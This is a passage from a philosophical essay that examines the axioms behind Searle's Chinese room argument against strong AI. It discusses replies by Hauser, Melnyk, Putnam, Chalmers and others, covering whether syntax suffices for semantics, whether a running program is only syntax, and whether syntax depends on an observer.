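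Hauser thinks Searle benefits from using the room and the third axiom to support each other, so that each "takes in the other's laundry". If the room shows that running a program doesn't guarantee content, Searle can reach his conclusion without the third axiom. He needs only the second, because something without content has no mind. But Searle appeals to the third axiom when critics question the operator's impression that he understands nothing, and he can point to the operator when they question the axiom.

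Hauser doesn't think the experiment works alone either. He suspects that tracing such a complex program by hand is inherently beyond human abilities. Someone working on paper would be too slow to hold a conversation, and someone working from memory would make too many mistakes. Mistral's model needs about 104 billion operations for each token, so a person who made one mistake in a million operations would make about 104,000 before producing the first token. Checking the work would reduce that number but take even longer. James Moor argued in 1988 that nobody could be the person in the room "even in principle", but a tendency to make mistakes is a weak reason for so strong a claim, because Searle can imagine an unusually careful person without giving that person any new kind of ability.

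Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, suspects that the axioms came first and that Searle may have intended the room only to dramatise them. People may find it obvious that the operator understands no Chinese because they already believe the third axiom, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. If so, Searle could drop the operator without losing anything essential, provided he has some other reason to believe that axiom.

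### Whether the third axiom is a logical truth

Even if syntax and semantics are defined differently, syntax could still be sufficient for semantics. A triangle with three equal sides must also have three equal angles, though these are different properties. For this reason the Churchlands accused Searle of begging the question, as did Shaffer before he turned to his modal argument.

Searle replied that denying the axiom leads to inconsistencies. Suppose that moving the Chinese symbols around produces thoughts in Chinese. The operator then gets bored and starts treating the symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window takes them for stock market predictions. Searle asks which meaning the system is producing now, or whether it is producing several at once.

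This isn't yet a contradiction. A believer in strong AI can say that the system means what its Chinese sentences mean, and that the other two people are misreading it. Some readings also don't fit the symbols. If the character for "yes" stands for moving White's king's pawn two squares, the second "yes" in the conversation is an illegal move. The operator can keep changing what the character stands for, but then he is making up the chess game as he goes.

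Melnyk gives a better example, in which someone learns which strings of Russian words are grammatical without learning what any of the words mean. This shows only that a person can know the syntax without knowing the meaning. The syntax might still determine the meaning in some way nobody can work out. Melnyk therefore adds another example, from logic. In the predicate calculus, the letter F can stand for "is French" in one exercise and "is a fish" in the next, while the rules for forming and deriving formulas stay the same, so the syntax can't determine the meaning.

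In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a method for reinterpreting words that works however rich the language is, so it addresses the possibility that rich programs are an exception. For example, we can pair a certain hamburger with the Moon and everything else with itself. We then let "the hamburger" refer to the Moon, and let "burned" apply to anything whose partner is burned. "The hamburger is burned" is now about the Moon, but it is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. If we adjust all the other words in the same way, which doesn't require anyone to run a program, no sentence changes from true to false and the rules for handling the symbols remain the same.

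So we can make a good case for the third axiom without the room, at least for states that are about something. A toothache isn't obviously about anything, so changing what symbols refer to gives no reason to think that a program couldn't produce one. But a Chinese speaker's sentences can be reinterpreted in the same way. Hauser compares a cherry farmer with the farmer's spreadsheet. Nobody doubts in practice that the entries marked "cherry" are about cherries, and the theoretical puzzles about them also arise for the farmer's own words and thoughts. Hauser concludes that these puzzles are no reason to think less of computers than of people.

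Searle can agree that form alone doesn't give a person's thoughts their meaning either, since he thinks the brain contributes more than form. For the axioms to count against computers in particular, a running program must contribute only form.

### Whether a running program is only syntax

Searle argued that the Chinese room argument doesn't depend on computation being human-executable. He rejected the Churchlands' comparison with light because electromagnetic waves have causal powers, whereas formal symbols have none except the power to bring about a program's next step. He argued that syntax can't cause understanding if it is something abstract. It might if it is the physical machinery, but strong AI holds that the choice of machinery doesn't matter. Searle saw no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness as it gives off heat. He thought the idea was scientifically out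 of the question and wouldn't help strong AI anyway, because the consciousness, like the heat, would come from the hardware.

This overlooks the possibility that understanding depends on how causes are organised. Many materials can have the same organisation, and each physical system that has it also has causal powers. Daniel Dennett, Margaret Boden and David Chalmers all objected that a computer running a program is not syntax alone. A program lying on a shelf can't even add, as Dennett remarked in 1987. Chalmers parodied Searle's argument in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the parody runs roughly as follows:

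1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

Searle might answer that a cake is crumbly because of its flour and butter. Following the recipe with wet sand would not produce a cake, whereas under strong AI a program can run on any material that can carry it. This is a real difference between recipes and programs, but it is not in any of the axioms. To use it, Searle would have to argue that understanding, like crumbliness, depends on what a thing is made of. The parody therefore damages his argument but gives no reason to think that strong AI is true.

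Hauser makes the same objection to the first axiom by comparing a program on a disk with the same program when it is running. The two have the same form, but nobody claims that the program on the disk is thinking. They differ in that one is running, which is not a formal property. Hauser accepts that this objection weakens one argument that digital computers can think, which is that thinking is a kind of computation and a universal machine can compute anything computable. Turing called such machines universal "considerations of speed apart", so if time matters to thinking, showing that a universal machine can compute the right function does not show that it can think.

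Searle could concede that running programs have causal powers but maintain that they have the wrong ones. His 1990 article has a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and he infers from it that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. If he means an equal power to cause minds, this is trivially true, and he still has to show that computers lack that power. If he means equal powers in general, the inference fails. Hauser points out that atomic bombs cause death, but dynamite can do so too without being as powerful.

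If running P is a causal process, Searle needs an example of that process occurring without understanding. The operator could provide one, but only if he can carry out the process, so what a person can do matters again.

### Two accounts of running a program

Melnyk argues that whether the first axiom is true depends on what it takes to run a program. A typical instruction is that if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I1, it must go into state S2 and produce output O1. Melnyk thinks Searle assumes that a machine runs a program if its physical states can be paired with the program's states so that they follow one another as the program specifies, and would have done so with other inputs. On this account, programming a machine only relates its states to each other, so the first axiom is true, and Melnyk thinks the whole argument is probably sound.

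His alternative also requires some of the machine's states to depend on particular things outside it. For example, whatever state plays the part of I1 might have to occur in response to red objects. Running a program would then involve more than syntax. A program for thinking about Vienna might require the right causal connection to Vienna, and the third axiom would give no reason to think such a program couldn't work.

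Melnyk claims only that Searle gives no good reason to prefer the first account. He denies that Searle can appeal to Turing. He thinks Turing's instruction to print a 1 must mean printing something that can stand for the number one, because otherwise the machine would not be computing a number. This reading is doubtful, because the machine prints the same marks whether or not anyone uses them as numbers, and its table does not specify what they stand for.

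The second account also seems to imply that driving software whose states must respond to real roads stops running whenever engineers test it on recorded camera data. Melnyk could allow a program to run on a machine that could be connected to the world but isn't. He suggests something like this for Searle's wall. He thinks it would make sense to say the wall runs a word processor if someone could attach a keyboard and a printer.

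But Melnyk also identifies a limit on the axioms that doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "program". The examples from Russian and logic involve only relations among symbols, so they do not show that symbols with the right connections to the outside world would still lack meaning. To rule out a robot that understands, Searle would need a stronger axiom. His only support for it was the story in which he sits inside the robot, so the argument would again depend on a person executing the program.

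### Whether syntax depends on an observer

In the 1990s Searle came to think he had conceded too much by allowing that computers have syntax. As *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) explains, he originally claimed that a machine's physical states, including its syntactic ones, don't determine what its symbols mean. He now claimed that a machine has no symbols unless somebody treats its states as symbols. If this is right, strong AI is unclear rather than false. Searle thought the point was obvious and wrote that he "should have seen it ten years ago."

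One of Searle's arguments starts from the fact that machines made of very different materials can run the same program. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* reconstructs him as inferring that anything can run it, so that even a wall can run a word processor. The inference is weak, since keys can be made of brass, steel or plastic, but not everything opens a given lock. But if it worked, Searle would no longer need a person to run the program. A wall would run whatever program a believer in strong AI proposed, presumably without understanding Chinese. The replies that a wall would not have responded correctly to other inputs were meant to block this result.

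Preston distinguishes this from a second argument, which Searle considered more fundamental because it doesn't depend on the wall example. Computation is defined in terms of syntax, and nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1, so computation is relative to an observer. What a person is thinking does not depend on an observer, so computation can't be sufficient for thought.

This is only partly true of the program that turned ▲ ○ ▲ ▲ into ▲ ▲ ○ ○. Whether it adds or subtracts depends on the reader, but the strip has two kinds of marks, and the rules changed three of them, regardless of who reads it. Searle could object that two hand-drawn triangles, which are never exactly alike, count as the same symbol only for someone who groups them together. But a vending machine responds the same way to two coins with different scratches, whether or not anyone is watching.

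Shaffer makes the general point in a footnote that structure is all that matters about syntax, and that structures are as real as anything else. Georges Rey similarly denies that a property must depend on an observer merely because physics doesn't define it. Physics doesn't define traffic jams either, yet they don't depend on an observer. John Haugeland adds that something counts as a symbol only if a system can reliably write it and read it back, which excludes most patterns an imaginative observer could find in a wall.

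Even if Searle were right about the word "computation", a believer in strong AI could restate the view without using it. If a light slice of bread counts as 0 and a dark one as 1, a toaster changes 0s into 1s, to adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia. Nobody has to read the bread this way for the toaster to make toast. Likewise, the believer could claim that understanding comes from a certain organisation of causes, whatever observers call it. This would no longer be a claim about formal symbols, and neither the axioms nor the relativity of syntax would refute it.

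### Computations beyond the operator's reach

The axioms would cover some computations that no person could carry out, but they leave out others.

| Computation | Can a person carry it out? | Does the first axiom apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | In principle | Yes, if running it is a purely formal matter |
| An oracle machine | Not the oracle's part | Yes, on the same condition |
| An analogue circuit | Only approximately | No, because its voltages are not formal symbols |
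| A program whose inputs must depend on red objects | Only with something to detect them | No, on Melnyk's second account |

The axioms help Searle most clearly with the oracle machine. Copeland objected that a clerk can't do everything the machine does, but the axioms don't require a clerk. The machine's queries and the oracle's answers are strings of symbols, and Putnam's method can change what they refer to without changing any of the machine's steps. If running the machine's program is purely formal, the third axiom applies to it even though no person could consult the oracle by following rules.

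Whether an ordinary laptop meets that condition is already disputed. The room avoids some of the dispute because the operator carries out the program rather than just having it written down in front of him, and doing so affects the paper and the people outside. Harnad's defence of Searle also relies on the operator's ability to report that he understands nothing, and the argument from the axioms includes nobody who could give such a report. Without the person, Searle can extend his argument to machines that nobody has built, but he has less evidence about existing computers.
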